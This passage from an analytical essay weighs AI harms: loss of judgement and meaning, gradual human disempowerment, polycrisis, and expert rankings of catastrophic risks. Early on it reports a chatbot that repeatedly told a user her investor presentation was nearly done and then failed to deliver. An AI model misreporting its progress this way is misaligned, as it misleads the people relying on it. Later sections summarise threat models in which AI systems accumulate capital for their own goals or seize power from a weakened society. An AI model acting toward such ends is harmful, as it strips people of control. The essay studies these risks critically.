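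These gains could outweigh serious failures. One business owner's chatbot promised her a presentation for investors, repeatedly told her it was nearly done, and failed ten hours before the meeting. She kept using it because she felt AI had taken her from 60% of her potential to more than 80%.

The study recorded how people felt and did not test whether she was right. It recruited committed users, so it would have missed anyone who had tried chatbots and given up. Google, which sells a chatbot, paid for the research and employed several of the researchers. The interviews took place in the spring and summer of 2025, before AI agents were widespread. Many participants were also worried about themselves. One man was about to ask a chatbot to do a simple sum when he stopped and told himself that he was "getting dumb". Few participants felt any more able to influence the labour market or the government,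 which is a separate worry about control over society.

Even if the gains are real, they may not be gains in what Krook means by autonomy. The New Yorker became better able to act on her wishes, but Krook worries about where those wishes come from. A chatbot that plays the big sister could easily help her act on her wishes while also shaping them, and the interviews provide no way to separate the two effects. Another participant's experience shows how the loss of autonomy might look. She repeatedly revised her emails with ChatGPT because she believed that whatever it wrote must be better than anything she could write. This is close to the self-devaluation Vallor fears, except that the woman said she had doubted herself in this way all her life.

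Some versions of the argument allow no contrary evidence. Heidegger said that people in flight from thinking would deny that they were fleeing, and Krook could call contented users happy slaves. If reports of lost agency and reports of increased agency both confirm the theory, interviews can't test it. A better test would be to take chatbots away from heavy users for a few months and compare their decisions with those they made before they first used one.

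### Meaning outside work

AI could also take away meaning by taking away jobs. Many philosophers are not very worried about this, because they think people can find meaning elsewhere. Mark Coeckelbergh points out that smoking and obesity create jobs but nobody recommends them, so we must already value other things more than jobs. John Danaher argues that people can achieve excellence, community and status through hobbies and voluntary work, which avoid faults built into paid work, such as hierarchy and limited autonomy. The economist Daniel Susskind calls work "the new opium". He suspects that people find meaning in it mainly because they spend most of their lives doing it, and that they would find meaning in something else if they did that instead.

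Scripter (2026), in *Is artificial intelligence a threat to meaningful work and living?*, accepts that work is not special in itself but denies that people can simply switch to other sources of meaning. One reason is that where people treat a job as proof that someone is a respectable member of society, a worker who loses it also loses respect, however many hobbies are available. The other is that people have what the philosopher Bernard Williams called "ground projects", undertakings that give them a reason to go on living, which they build up over years and can't replace at will. A trucker who has built his life around the road and loses his job to self-driving lorries may find no meaning in a choir, even if other people do.

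Scripter calls this the accessibility problem. He thinks AI could make it worse than earlier technologies did, because AI could remove a source of meaning suddenly (a "meaning whack") and could eliminate a whole kind of role (a "meaning wipe"). In the second case, the trucker couldn't move to another firm. A universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone whether or not they work, would replace some of the trucker's wages but not the life he had built.

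I find this convincing but incomplete. It fits Marienthal, where people borrowed fewer library books despite having endless free time. But the social reason probably explains more of the harm than the personal one. The long-term unemployed Germans became happier when they officially retired, although they had gained only a more respectable label. A retired trucker has lost the same ground project as one made redundant, but nobody thinks less of him. If that is right, Amigud's idea of treating displacement as early retirement could prevent much of the damage, though attitudes would have to change faster than AI displaced people.

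Scripter limits the argument to a transitional period when some people have lost their work and many others still have theirs. He grants that later generations who have never known paid work may have nothing to grieve. So his paper supports the idea that AI could take meaning from a great many people, but counts against the loss being permanent.

Scripter's account also fits badly with Krook's. Scripter holds that what gives a life meaning depends largely on what the person has come to care about over time. On that view, someone who grew up following an AI system's advice and built a life she loved around it could have a perfectly meaningful life. Krook would say that she had lost the one thing for which nothing can compensate. Anyone who uses both accounts to support the first premise has to decide which is right about her.

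### Could people recover?

So far the effects are not universal. Among the people Beacock and colleagues interviewed, a teacher in Singapore with close friends and plenty of interests used AI for paperwork and saw it strictly as a tool. A young man in the semiconductor industry used it often and noticed no effect on his agency. Those with the least stable lives relied on it most widely and reported the largest gains. If dependence harms people, it will probably harm some far more than others.

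It is also unclear whether the loss would be permanent. Krook calls the decline of autonomy irrevocable at the start of his paper, but by the end he says only that people may take a long time to regain their skills. In his own example, Spears regained control of her life after thirteen years. Heidegger didn't think the danger was final either. He doubted that any group could direct the course of the atomic age, but he thought people could use technical devices and still keep themselves free of them, an attitude he called releasement.

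Unlike extinction, the loss of independent judgement could be reversed. Hebrew was out of everyday speech for well over a thousand years before people revived it from books and prayers, and millions of children now speak it. Reviving the habit of independent judgement might be harder than reviving a language, but it would not require everyone to have kept the habit. The Amish already discuss new technologies before deciding whether to adopt them, and some similar group would probably refuse to use AI advisers.

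The most serious reason for doubt is that people might not want to recover. People also use judgement to notice that something has gone wrong, so if they lose it, they may not notice the loss. Some evidence suggests that people prefer to keep the life they are used to. The philosopher Felipe De Brigard (2010) asked students to imagine learning that their whole life had been a computer simulation and being offered the chance to leave it for real life. Nearly half of those who were told nothing about that real life chose to stay. People who had never made a major decision without AI might be similarly reluctant to start. Recovery would then be slow and unpopular but still possible, unlike recovery from human extinction.

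### The aliens' offer

The BBC Science Focus essay *AI becoming sentient is risky, but that's not the big threat* uses a thought experiment to argue that survival is not everything. Aliens offer humanity a choice. They will either invade, in which case we could try to resist, or leave the planet alone after replacing us with doppelgangers that eat, talk and work as we do but can't think independently, create anything or want anything except to keep the existing order going. The essay asks whether the second option is better or "worse than the peril of extinction".

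Most people would presumably fight, but they need not think the doppelgangers' world is worse than extinction, because an invasion only risks extinction. Let a free human future be worth 1 and extinction 0. Let q be the chance of defeating the aliens and b the value of the doppelgangers' world. If we ignore the casualties of the war, fighting is worth q × 1 + (1 − q) × 0 = q and accepting the offer is worth b, so it makes sense to fight whenever q is greater than b. Someone who gives humanity a 30% chance and values the doppelgangers' world at 0.2 will fight, even though she thinks that world is better than extinction. We could infer that she thinks it is worse only if she would fight with no chance of winning.

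Another problem with the offer is that the aliens would *replace* us. Everyone now alive would be gone, so anyone who wants to live has good reason to fight, whatever they think about creativity. The choice is between certain extinction with copies and possible extinction without them. It is also unclear whether the copies feel anything. If they don't, nobody in their world has a life that could go well or badly.

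A fairer version would leave everyone alive and remove only their ability to think for themselves. They would still enjoy their dinners, love their children and grieve for their parents. Many of us would find this horrifying and might take large risks to avoid it. But it is much less obvious that we would rather be dead, and I doubt many parents would choose death for their children instead.

The original version does show that we want to preserve more than the outward activity of human life, because a planet on which human-shaped things go through the motions would be no consolation for losing humanity. Writers on existential risk would agree, and would count the doppelgangers' world as an existential catastrophe because it would permanently destroy humanity's potential. This is awkward for the essay, which dismisses talk of existential risk from advanced AI as "a magician's distraction".

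The essay's real concern is how close we are to becoming doppelgangers ourselves, which we can't learn from the alien scenario. The essay describes writing apps that offer to decide where a story should go, and people who say they are glad to be rid of the work of thinking. The aliens take everything from everyone at once, whereas a novelist who accepts a plot twist from an app still has to decide whether it is any good, and can reject the next one.

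### Is a damaged life worse than none?

"More fundamental" can describe either survival or judgement and meaning. Survival is more fundamental in the sense that people must be alive to exercise judgement or lead a meaningful life. But if judgement and meaning are what make survival worth having, they are more fundamental as the source of its value. Both claims can be true, and neither is enough to establish which loss would be worse.

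If judgement and meaning were the only things that made life worth living, a world that lost them completely would be worth nothing, which is as bad as extinction but no worse. To be worse than extinction, it would have to contain enough suffering to make people's lives worth less than nothing, and writers who make this argument mostly describe comfortable futures. If pleasure or affection also has some value, such a future would be better than an empty world.

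Healthy people are also poor judges of lives they would hate to lead. Bruno, Bernheim, Ledoux and colleagues (2011) surveyed French people with locked-in syndrome, who are conscious but almost completely paralysed. Of the 65 who rated their wellbeing, 47 said they were happy, though many outsiders would have guessed that such a life was worse than death. The unhappiest may not have replied, and those who did still had their judgement, so the survey doesn't test the future Krook describes.

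The comparison with unemployment is easier. If everyone permanently lost the ability to judge for themselves, that would be worse than almost any number of lost jobs. But the two harms are rarely separate in practice, because losing a job is one way people lose meaning. For a 50-year-old illustrator who can no longer sell her work, the loss of income and the loss of meaning are part of the same problem.

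The best case for putting judgement and meaning ahead of survival relies on probability, not on the claim that a damaged life is worse than none. As in the example of the authoritarian world government, a partial loss can outweigh a small chance of extinction if it is certain and permanent. If the loss is temporary, the comparison can reverse. Suppose AI took away a fifth of what makes everyone's life worth living, and people recovered after a century. If humanity then lasted another million years, the loss would be 0.2 × 100 / 1,000,000, or 0.002% of the value of the future, and even a 0.01% chance of extinction would be worse.

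## The argument that the deeper threat is to human control over society

People could keep their judgement and sense of purpose but still lose their say over the society they live in, as many political prisoners have. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that AI could take that say away from everyone without a machine uprising, because institutions would stop needing people. A permanent loss would be an existential catastrophe even if everyone lived in comfort, because it would close off most of the futures people might choose.

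Nobody has ever been in charge of humanity, so it isn't obvious what losing control would mean. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) defines control at this scale as humanity's collective capacity to set and reset the goals that determine its future. People exercise this capacity through elections, strikes, boycotts and arguments. They could lose it through a long series of local decisions to delegate to AI, many of them sensible.

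### Why institutions serve people

Kulveit and colleagues start from the fact that economies, governments and cultures serve people fairly well. One reason is that people steer them on purpose, by voting and by choosing what to buy. The other is that these systems depend on people. Companies need workers and customers, and governments need people to pay taxes, staff offices and fight. This dependence is easy to overlook because no large institution has ever managed without people.

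The state's dependence on people has mattered most when governments would have preferred to ignore them. Britain extended the vote to nearly all men in 1918, after conscripting many who could not vote. On 9 October 1989, about 70,000 people marched through Leipzig against the East German government, and the armed forces waiting for them did not fire. The Berlin Wall opened a month later. Automated forces would have fired if ordered to.

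AI gradually removes institutions' dependence on people. A firm replaces its clerks because software is cheaper, and a ministry replaces its analysts for the same reason. With each replacement, people lose some of their power to withhold labour, and as their incomes fall, their spending has less influence. Institutions can then drift away from what people want. Many already reward things that harm people, such as profitable pollution, and AI systems may pursue those rewards more effectively than human managers do. Drift in one domain also speeds up drift in the others. Companies that employ hardly anyone can spend their profits on lobbying for laws that favour them, while AI-made news and entertainment gets people used to the result. Eventually people can no longer command resources or affect decisions.

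Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative disempowerment, in which people may grow richer while their share of wealth and influence shrinks, from absolute disempowerment, in which they can no longer secure what they need to live. Relative disempowerment might be pleasant for a long time.

*AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, a 2020 report by Andrew Critch and David Krueger, described the economic part of this argument, tracing a path from unemployment to extinction through autonomous corporations. Critch and Krueger call a technology "prepotent" if it would transform the world and people could not stop it. A machine economy could become prepotent as a whole even if no single developer had built it, so nobody in particular would be responsible for making it safe. People would then die of side effects, because an economy that did not need them would have no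 commercial reason to keep its waste, or its use of land and energy, within limits they could survive.

That version requires an economy that runs entirely without people, with robots that can mine, build and repair. The version described by Kulveit and colleagues, including Krueger, can begin much sooner, because a government can safely ignore some people while it still needs others.

### Evidence from oil states

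The closest precedent is the rentier state, which gets its income from oil or minerals rather than from its citizens' work. *Position* (2026), a paper that proposes taxing the tokens AI models process, says that most citizens of Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty because their governments have no incentive to look after them. That is wrong about Saudi Arabia and Oman, whose citizens mostly live well and receive free health care but have no power to vote out their rulers.

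The Gulf states also complicate the theory. Migrants do most of the work in Qatar and the United Arab Emirates, and both economies would stop without them, yet they have almost no political influence because employers can replace any one of them. Citizens, whose labour matters far less, get generous benefits because rulers want them to stay quiet. This suggests that people who are needed have influence only if they are also hard to replace or able to cause trouble. That makes the argument about AI more worrying, since AI will make many people replaceable long before it makes humanity unnecessary. But it also means that a government might look after people it has no use for if they could still bring it down.

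Statistical studies disagree about whether oil harms democracy. Michael Ross (2001) found that oil-rich countries tend to be less democratic. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo (2011) followed countries for up to two centuries and found that they did not generally become less democratic as they relied more on oil and minerals. Norway was a democracy before it struck oil in 1969 and has remained one. Perhaps oil money mainly helps whoever is already in power. That would be encouraging for established democracies but discouraging elsewhere, and the research institute V-Dem estimated in 2025 that 72% of the world's people lived in autocracies. No oil state is a full test of the argument, because all of them still need human soldiers and officials.

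### Collapse through accumulated harms

Kasirzadeh contrasts a decisive catastrophe with an accumulative one, in which many AI systems do limited damage in different places and each kind of damage makes the others worse. On this route, society breaks down instead of running smoothly without people, and this can happen without a superintelligence overwhelming every important system at once.

Her example, the "perfect storm MISTER", is set in 2035. The name stands for manipulation, insecurity, surveillance and the erosion of trust, economic destabilisation, and rights infringement. People can hardly tell deepfakes from real footage, and propagandists tailor them to individuals. Criminals break into smart refrigerators and mirrors and link them into networks that can attack infrastructure. Small laboratories use AI to design pathogens. Government surveillance is so close that people censor themselves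 and stop trusting officials or the press. Trading algorithms and deceptive financial products make markets fragile.

Then an AI-driven cyberattack hits power grids on three continents. The blackouts cause markets to crash, and riots follow. People who no longer believe any official source can't agree on what is happening, and governments dealing with crises at home can't cooperate. Regional conflicts grow into wars, and civilisation may never recover. In a healthy society, the same attack might have caused only a month of severe disruption.

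Kasirzadeh considers the objection that past civilisations have collapsed without ending humanity. She replies that the modern world is far more tightly connected, as Covid-19 showed. The pandemic showed how fast a shock can spread, but it is poor evidence that a collapse would be irreversible, because the world economy was larger in 2021 than in 2019. Long blackouts would shut down the data centres that AI runs on, so even if civilisation collapsed, AI would lose much of its hold over people. This is nearly the opposite of what Kulveit and colleagues fear.

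In *A polycrisis threat model for AI* (2025), the philosopher Adam Bales explains more fully how the harms might combine. He argues that AI will cause several kinds of harm, that they will do much more damage together than they would separately, and that the total could amount to an existential catastrophe. He expects the harms to compound mainly because they weaken society's capacity to respond. Unemployment and inequality can cause unrest that weakens the state. Repeated emergencies exhaust institutions, as Covid-19 exhausted British hospitals. Rich people in gated communities may not notice the damage, and disinformation makes it hard for everyone else to agree on a remedy.

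Suppose a society can prevent or repair 80% of the damage from a single crisis. If two crises that each threaten 100 units of damage came years apart, they would leave 20 units each, or 40 in total. If they came together and the overstretched society could prevent or repair only 50% of the damage, they would leave 100 units in total.

Bales describes three ways such a polycrisis could become existential. A few people or states might gain lasting control of everyone else. Competition might push organisations to hand most decisions to AI systems that pursue crude targets such as GDP. Or an AI system might seize power more easily because it already held much of it and society could not resist. In the four-premise argument for extinction, the third possibility raises the chance that nobody stops the system in time, and doubling that chance doubles the overall probability of extinction.

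Bales deliberately looks only at what could go wrong. He concedes that harms can also offset each other, as when a dramatic accident leads to stricter regulation. His argument shows that a polycrisis deserves study, and he doesn't claim that one is likely.

### A chain from job loss to lost influence

If any of these arguments is right, unemployment, deskilling and concentrated power could each be a stage on the way to an existential catastrophe, so it is a mistake to treat them only as competing concerns. The more likely the later stages are, the more this adds to their importance.

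*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) sketches a short version of the chain, in which AI displaces people from their jobs and they can no longer afford to survive. It leaves out why governments would let this happen. That step is needed because people without wages go hungry only if nobody shares the proceeds of automation with them. The table gives a longer version.

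| Stage | What happens | What could break the chain |
|---|---|---|
| Displacement | AI does most paid work more cheaply than people | Scarce computing power, or customers who insist on human service |
| Dependence | Households live on state payments instead of wages | Widespread ownership of AI companies |
| Revenue | Governments raise most of their money from a few AI companies | Taxes and spending commitments that are hard to repeal |
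| Leverage | Strikes and refusals to serve no longer threaten anyone | Police and armies that still need human consent |
| Deskilling | Officials can't check the AI advice they follow | Trained staff who regularly work without AI |
| Capture | Elections continue but no longer change policy | Courts, voters and protesters, while officials still obey the law |
| Lock-in | Nobody can restore human influence | AI systems that people can still replace or switch off |

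This chain of events is far from complete. In the 2024 fiscal year, individual income taxes and payroll taxes supplied about 84% of US federal revenue, compared with 11% from corporation tax, so the government still depends heavily on people having incomes. It would depend on them much less if most of its revenue came from a handful of companies that could threaten to leave.

The deskilling stage may be the easiest to overstate. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) extends the delegation loop to institutions, which come to treat human deliberation as an expensive delay until people can no longer contest decisions. But the evidence that experts lose established skills is thin, and people can contest a decision they couldn't have made themselves. A tenant can know that an algorithm decided her eviction without understanding how it works. Deskilling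 matters more when people have to run things themselves afterwards. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* adds that an enfeebled society might mismanage dangerous technologies it had inherited, including ones unrelated to AI.

If, to use an invented figure, each of the six stages after mass displacement of workers had a 70% chance of following from the one before, displacement would lead to permanent disempowerment about 12% of the time (0.7⁶ ≈ 0.118). Halving the chance of any one stage, for instance by keeping the police human, would halve that overall chance. The stages needn't come in this order, though, and a coup could skip most of them.

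On these figures, unemployment's link to disempowerment could matter more than everything else about it. That would also change which policies help most. Retraining illustrators as plumbers reduces unemployment, but it helps prevent disempowerment only if AI and robots can't do the plumbing. Requiring soldiers to be human would create few jobs but might do more to protect people's influence.

### Low influence and permanent loss

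Sienicki and Sienicki use two quantities to separate a society in which people have little influence from one in which they can never regain it. H(t), on a scale from 0 to 1, stands for people's effective influence at time t. Q is the probability that people avoid losing that influence permanently, given that some hazardous process F is under way. So

P(permanent loss | F) = 1 − Q.

H was low in Norway in 1943 because Norwegians had very little influence over their government under German occupation, but they regained it in 1945. In 2040, by contrast, a country's people might hold free elections and overrule AI systems whenever they liked, so H would be high, while the last engineers who could run the power grid without AI were retiring. Q could then be falling without anyone feeling less free.

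Losing human control over society is an existential catastrophe only if the loss is permanent. A society with an H near 0 may be dreadful to live in, but if it can recover, humanity keeps its long-term potential. Delegation is even further from an existential catastrophe, since people delegate all the time and keep the right to change their minds.

Permanence needs separate evidence, because people who have failed to regain influence by some date may still regain it later. Showing that the loss was permanent would require explaining why elections, strikes, sabotage and breakdowns in the AI systems would all fail to restore human influence for as long as humanity might otherwise have lasted. Nobody has come close to showing this, and the word "irreversible" in many accounts of disempowerment obscures how much would have to be proved.

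The same paper also divides existential risk by whether it involves a civilisation-scale catastrophe. If E is an existential outcome and C such a catastrophe, then

P(E) = P(E and C) + P(E and not C).

Gradual disempowerment belongs to the second term. Forecasts of how many people AI will kill, such as those by the Forecasting Research Institute's panel, omit this term, so even a perfectly accurate forecast could understate the total risk.

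H doesn't specify whose influence counts, an important gap that Sienicki and Sienicki acknowledge. If twelve people owned all the AI systems and commanded the police, humans would still be in control, but hardly any of them would have a say. For most people, this might feel much like rule by machines. It might be easier to reverse, because dictators quarrel and die, although AI could help a regime outlast its founders. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a critique on the Alignment Forum, includes a guess that gradual disempowerment is a tenth as likely as a catastrophe from extreme concentration of power or from misaligned AI.

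### Could people keep control without being needed?

Pensioners are a counterexample to the claim that governments look after people only because they need their work. Few employers or armies want them, yet rich democracies spend more on pensions than on almost anything else. Pensioners vote, and younger people expect to grow old. If votes and laws can protect people who no longer work, perhaps they could protect everyone.

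Pensioners keep their political rights without working, which is a good reason to doubt that unemployment would automatically lead to disempowerment. But a vote matters only because officials act on the result, and they do so partly because other people would otherwise stop cooperating. A president who ignores an election needs soldiers willing to enforce that decision. If machines did the enforcing, the law would protect people only as long as whoever controlled the machines respected it. Pensioners have never had to rely on the law alone, because those in power still needed other people's cooperation.

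*How to Count AIs* (2026) proposes that AI agents act through corporations with human owners, so that people would receive the returns from automation. In response to the objection that this would hasten human disempowerment, it argues that the returns have to go somewhere, and it leaves other kinds of disempowerment for politics to address. It also acknowledges that owners might rationally pay their AI systems "salaries" in the form of assets that the systems could use for their own goals.

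Control of capital could pass from people to AI systems slowly. Suppose people own 99% of all capital and AI systems control 1%. Capital earns 10% a year, AI systems reinvest everything, and people spend enough that their holdings grow by only 7% a year. AI systems would then need about 166 years to control half of all capital.

People could lose their property much faster through politics. Alaska has paid its residents a yearly dividend from its oil wealth since 1982. In 2016 the governor vetoed about half the payment, and the state's supreme court ruled the following year that residents had no automatic right to it. Ownership is also already very unequal, as the richest tenth of American households hold around nine-tenths of household-owned shares. Kulveit and colleagues argue that redistribution only shifts the burden from one institution to another, because people who have lost economic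 power and turn to the state for an income become more dependent on it just as it needs them less.

Handing decisions to AI might even be an improvement. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* points out that humans are often selfish and incompetent, and that AI systems which shared our goals could increase our effective control. A patient gets more of what she wants by trusting a good surgeon than by operating on herself. A citizen could likewise get more of what she wants if an AI representative read every bill and lobbied for her.

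One of Kulveit's co-authors replies in a comment on *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI* that even perfectly loyal AI representatives might fail to solve collective problems. If several states in an arms race each had a brilliant AI diplomat, the diplomats might negotiate a settlement, or they might race to make binding threats that ruled one out. The co-author is unsure, and thinks the answer depends on whether such problems get easier or harder when everyone becomes cleverer together. A simpler problem is that a representative supplies advice and argument but no leverage, and so is little use to people whom those in power can safely ignore.

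A slow process should leave time to correct it, and Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, thinks people would use that time. He objects that Kasirzadeh and Kulveit and colleagues model only the feedback that makes things worse. In their scenarios, people see catastrophe approaching but hardly resist, whereas the Luddites broke machines, farm labourers destroyed threshing machines in the 1830s, and Hollywood writers struck in 2023 for limits on AI. Many of the workers AI threatens are skilled professionals, who may be better at organising. Countries also differ, so Europe might cushion job losses that could cause upheaval in the United States. Jedlička expects fear of advanced AI to cause serious conflict, possibly before the technology arrives.

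He is right that the scenarios leave out too much. A process that must overcome opposition in every country is much less likely to become global and permanent than one that nobody resists. But his examples show the limits of resistance. The Luddites lost, and the writers won concessions from studios that still needed scripts. A strike against a studio that could make films without writers would achieve little. People have the most power to bargain for lasting protections now, which is also why *Position* calls for taxes on AI before governments lose interest in their citizens.

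*Memetic Capture* (2026) offers a different reason why time might not help. People can recognise economic or political disempowerment, but they judge culture by preferences that culture itself has shaped. If AI gradually changed what they wanted, they might never feel a loss and so never resist. This could happen, but the same reasoning would apply to culture without AI. Culture has always shaped people's preferences, and they have still turned against slavery, foot-binding and their parents' religion.

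Competition is probably the stronger obstacle. Bales notes that any group that gives up AI on its own may lose out to groups that don't. Governments phased out most ozone-destroying chemicals after 1987, when companies had affordable substitutes. Governments have also known about global warming for decades but still struggle to stop it, because cutting emissions is costly for a country that acts alone. Giving up AI would be more like cutting emissions, so people could see disempowerment coming for years and still fail to prevent it.

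### Indicators of disempowerment

Kulveit and colleagues suggest what to measure in each domain. In the economy, researchers could track AI's share of GDP separately from the shares of labour and capital, and how much money AI systems spend without supervision. In culture, they could track how much popular content AI produces and how many people form close relationships with it. In politics, warning signs would include laws too complicated for people to follow, a growing role for AI in policing and policy, and elections that make less difference. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* proposes regular tests of literacy, numeracy, attention and working memory to detect a general decline in ability.

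*Who's in Charge?* (2026) provides some early data from about 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude. It looked for "situational disempowerment", as when a user's beliefs become distorted or she acts against her own values, and found a severe potential for it in fewer than one in a thousand conversations. The paper distinguishes this from the more permanent, structural disempowerment that Kulveit and colleagues describe, but suggests how the two might connect. If people working with AI produced work that reflected their own values less, but still outcompeted people working alone, much important work could drift away from human values. A low rate among individuals is therefore only mildly reassuring, and it does not measure who controls institutions such as the police.

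Many of these measures would be hard to interpret. AI's share of GDP could rise sharply while voters still taxed and regulated AI as they pleased. Elections were an imperfect means of control even before AI. Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page (2014) studied 1,779 American policy questions. Once they accounted for the wishes of the rich and of organised interests, they found that average citizens had almost no influence on the outcome. Critics reply that average and rich Americans agree on most questions, so ordinary people often get what they want anyway. A researcher who found little popular influence in 2035 would have to show that it had fallen and that AI was the reason.

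Most of these indicators measure H, which could be high even while Q falls. A better guide to Q would be what happens when people try to take a job back from AI. In 2025 the payments company Klarna, which had boasted that its chatbot did the work of 700 customer service agents, began recruiting people again so that customers could always reach a human. It could do this because plenty of people still knew how to do the work. Governments could run similar tests by having staff operate a benefits office or a section of the power grid without AI for a week each year and recording how long they took to restore normal service.

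## How experts and the public have ranked the harms

Nobody has measured unemployment, lost judgement and extinction on the same scale, so most rankings of AI's harms come from asking people. The answers depend on who is asked and whether they are asked which harm is worst or which worries them most.

### A panel of 272 experts

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) contains the most detailed ranking so far. It reports a Delphi study, a survey in which experts answer in rounds, see each other's anonymous reasons and may revise their answers. The 272 participants, from 37 countries, had each worked on AI risk for at least two years or published at least three substantial pieces of research on it. The three rounds took place between September and November 2025, and 214 people completed all of them.

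The study divided the dangers of AI into 24 risks. For each risk they knew about, experts spread 100 points across five levels of harm (negligible, minor, substantial, severe and catastrophic) according to how likely they thought each level was over the next five years. They did this for two scenarios: "business as usual", in which governments and organisations add no new protections against AI risks, and "pragmatic mitigations", in which they make reasonable, cost-effective efforts.

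The severity score is an average of the levels, numbered from 1 to 5 and weighted by their probabilities. MIT FutureTech's *Severity × Likelihood*, a page by the research group behind the study, gives the example of a risk with a 20% chance of negligible harm, 30% of minor, 30% of substantial, 15% of severe and 5% of catastrophic harm. Multiplying each probability by the number of its level and adding up the results gives a score of

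0.2 + 0.6 + 0.9 + 0.6 + 0.25 = 2.55.

The table shows the five risks with the highest scores under business as usual, followed by two others that matter for comparing the harms.

| Risk | Mean severity (1 to 5) | Chance of catastrophic harm by 2030, business as usual | The same, with pragmatic mitigations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% | 12% |
| Competitive dynamics | 3.49 | 16.6% | 7% |
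| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% | 12% |
| Power centralization | 3.47 | 18.0% | 11% |
| False information | 3.44 | 12.8% | 5% to 10% |
| AI misalignment | Outside the top five | About 17% | 9% |
| Inequality and unemployment | Outside the top five | Over 10% | 11% |

"Dangerous capabilities" covers AI systems that could cause mass harm through abilities such as deception or weapons design, whether or not anyone intends it. "Weapons and cyberattacks" covers people who deliberately use AI to attack others. Misalignment means an AI system acts against the goals or values of the people it is supposed to serve. Loss of human agency and overreliance on AI also had a 5% to 10% chance of catastrophic harm with mitigations.

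The order within the top five means very little. Only 0.05 points separate first place from fifth, and the margins of error for catastrophic harm overlap widely (12% to 22% for competitive dynamics and 17% to 26% for dangerous capabilities). Mitigations made a much bigger difference, lowering severity scores by 0.36 to 0.53 points.

Mitigations also reduced some risks more than others. The chance of catastrophe from misalignment fell by about 8 points to 9%, slightly below the 11% for inequality and unemployment. So the panel thinks that if governments and companies make a reasonable effort, AI is at least as likely to cause a catastrophe through the economy as through misaligned goals. One expert explained that inequality is deeply entrenched, and that automation could put some people out of work while enriching the owners of the systems. Taken at face value, these estimates support the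 view that job loss deserves more attention than rogue AI.

There are reasons not to take it at face value. Experts rated only the risks they said they knew about, so 66 people were eligible to rate inequality and unemployment and 125 to rate misalignment. Differences between the ratings may therefore partly reflect differences between the groups of specialists, and people tend to specialise in what worries them. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge this, and add that experts on a subject often give extreme outcomes higher probabilities than good forecasters do. In forecasting tournaments, estimates of the chance of a catastrophe that would kill some 800 million people by 2030 ranged from 0.01% to 0.35%.

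The figures are also averages, so a worried minority can raise them considerably. For example, if 60 of 80 experts gave a 4% chance of catastrophe and the other 20 gave 60%, the average would be 18%, although no expert would have given a figure close to that. The panel disagreed most about the probability of catastrophic outcomes.

### A million deaths or $100 billion

The biggest problem is the severity scale, which describes each level for ten kinds of harm, including physical harm, financial loss, and damage to democracy and privacy. Harm is catastrophic if it kills more than a million people or costs more than $100 billion. MIT FutureTech notes that if a risk could cause several kinds of harm, experts were to use the highest level that any of them reached. A risk therefore has to pass only one threshold, so the easiest one to pass matters most.

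Dividing $100 billion by a million deaths gives $100,000 a life. Governments use far higher figures. The US Department of Transportation's value of a statistical life, the amount it considers worth spending to prevent one expected death, was $13.7 million for 2024. At that rate, a million deaths are equivalent to a loss of $13.7 trillion, which is 137 times the financial threshold. The $100,000 figure is close to the average value in the world's poorest countries, which the economists Kip Viscusi and Clayton Masterman estimated in 2017 at about $107,000. But much of the economic damage that the panel had in mind would happen in rich countries.

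The low threshold makes economic harms look worse relative to deadly ones. AI would cause a catastrophe on this scale if two million people each lost $50,000 in pay because of it. The Burning Glass Institute estimates that the United States is missing 1.5 million white-collar jobs, which would be enough if AI had caused the whole shortfall and each job paid $67,000 a year. That would be a serious loss, but few people would put it in the same category as a pandemic that killed over a million.

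The same thing happens lower on the scale, where "substantial" harm means 1 to 99 deaths or a loss of $1 million to $100 million. PPC Land, a trade publication, quotes a panelist who called the question "severely flawed" for this reason. The panelist pointed out that if AI puts 200 graphic designers on $50,000 salaries out of work for a year, the damage exceeds $1 million, even if everyone else benefits. The loss would be $10 million, and if just over 20 designers lost their jobs, the harm would fall in the same category as a plane crash that killed 99 people.

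It is hard to say how far this distorted the results, because the scale also describes a catastrophic financial loss as "economic collapse". A loss of $100 billion is far too small for that, at less than 0.1% of what the world produces in a year. Experts who went by the dollar figure would probably have thought AI quite likely to cost workers that much by 2030, while those who went by the words would have thought a catastrophic loss very unlikely. The average of 11% suggests that many went by the words, in which case the low threshold raised the figure for inequality and unemployment by less than the arithmetic implies.

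Saeri and colleagues acknowledge these difficulties. They originally set the financial threshold at $10 billion, but raised it when people testing the survey objected that it was too low. This left a gap in the scale, so a loss of $50 billion falls between "severe" and "catastrophic". They also concede that the descriptions may not match across kinds of harm, and suggest that a permanent authoritarian takeover might be closer in severity to 100 million deaths than to one million.

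The top of the scale has the opposite fault, because it puts an "existential threat to humanity" on the same level as a million deaths, although human extinction would kill about 8,200 times as many people. Averaging the scores makes this worse. A risk that was certain to kill 10,000 people would count as severe and score 4. A risk with an even chance of killing 50 people or everyone alive would also score 4, the midpoint between 3 and 5, although its expected death toll is over four billion. We therefore can't learn from the study whether experts think extinction is the worst of the harms, since the results would be much the same either way.

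The five-year horizon also suits some harms better than others. Saeri and colleagues chose it so that experts could draw on trends they could already see, which is sensible for cybercrime. But a generation of doctors who never learned to diagnose without AI would barely have started work by 2030, and a gradual loss of human control might take decades.

### Causes and harms in one list

Several of the 24 risks are causes of harm rather than harms themselves. Competitive dynamics, which shares the highest severity score, means a race between developers or states that makes them more likely to release unsafe systems. The race harms people only if one of those systems does damage. Governance failure also causes harm only indirectly.

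One disaster can therefore count several times. Suppose a company rushing to beat its rivals releases a model that helps a terrorist make a virus. An expert could reasonably count the deaths under competitive dynamics, dangerous capabilities, or weapons and cyberattacks. For this reason, MIT Sloan's *International AI experts warn of potentially catastrophic risks from AI* (2026) warns readers not to combine the probabilities into a single figure. The panel gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe under business as usual. Treating those 18 risks as independent would imply a chance of 85% or more of at least one catastrophe by 2030 (1 − 0.9¹⁸ ≈ 0.85), which the study does not support.

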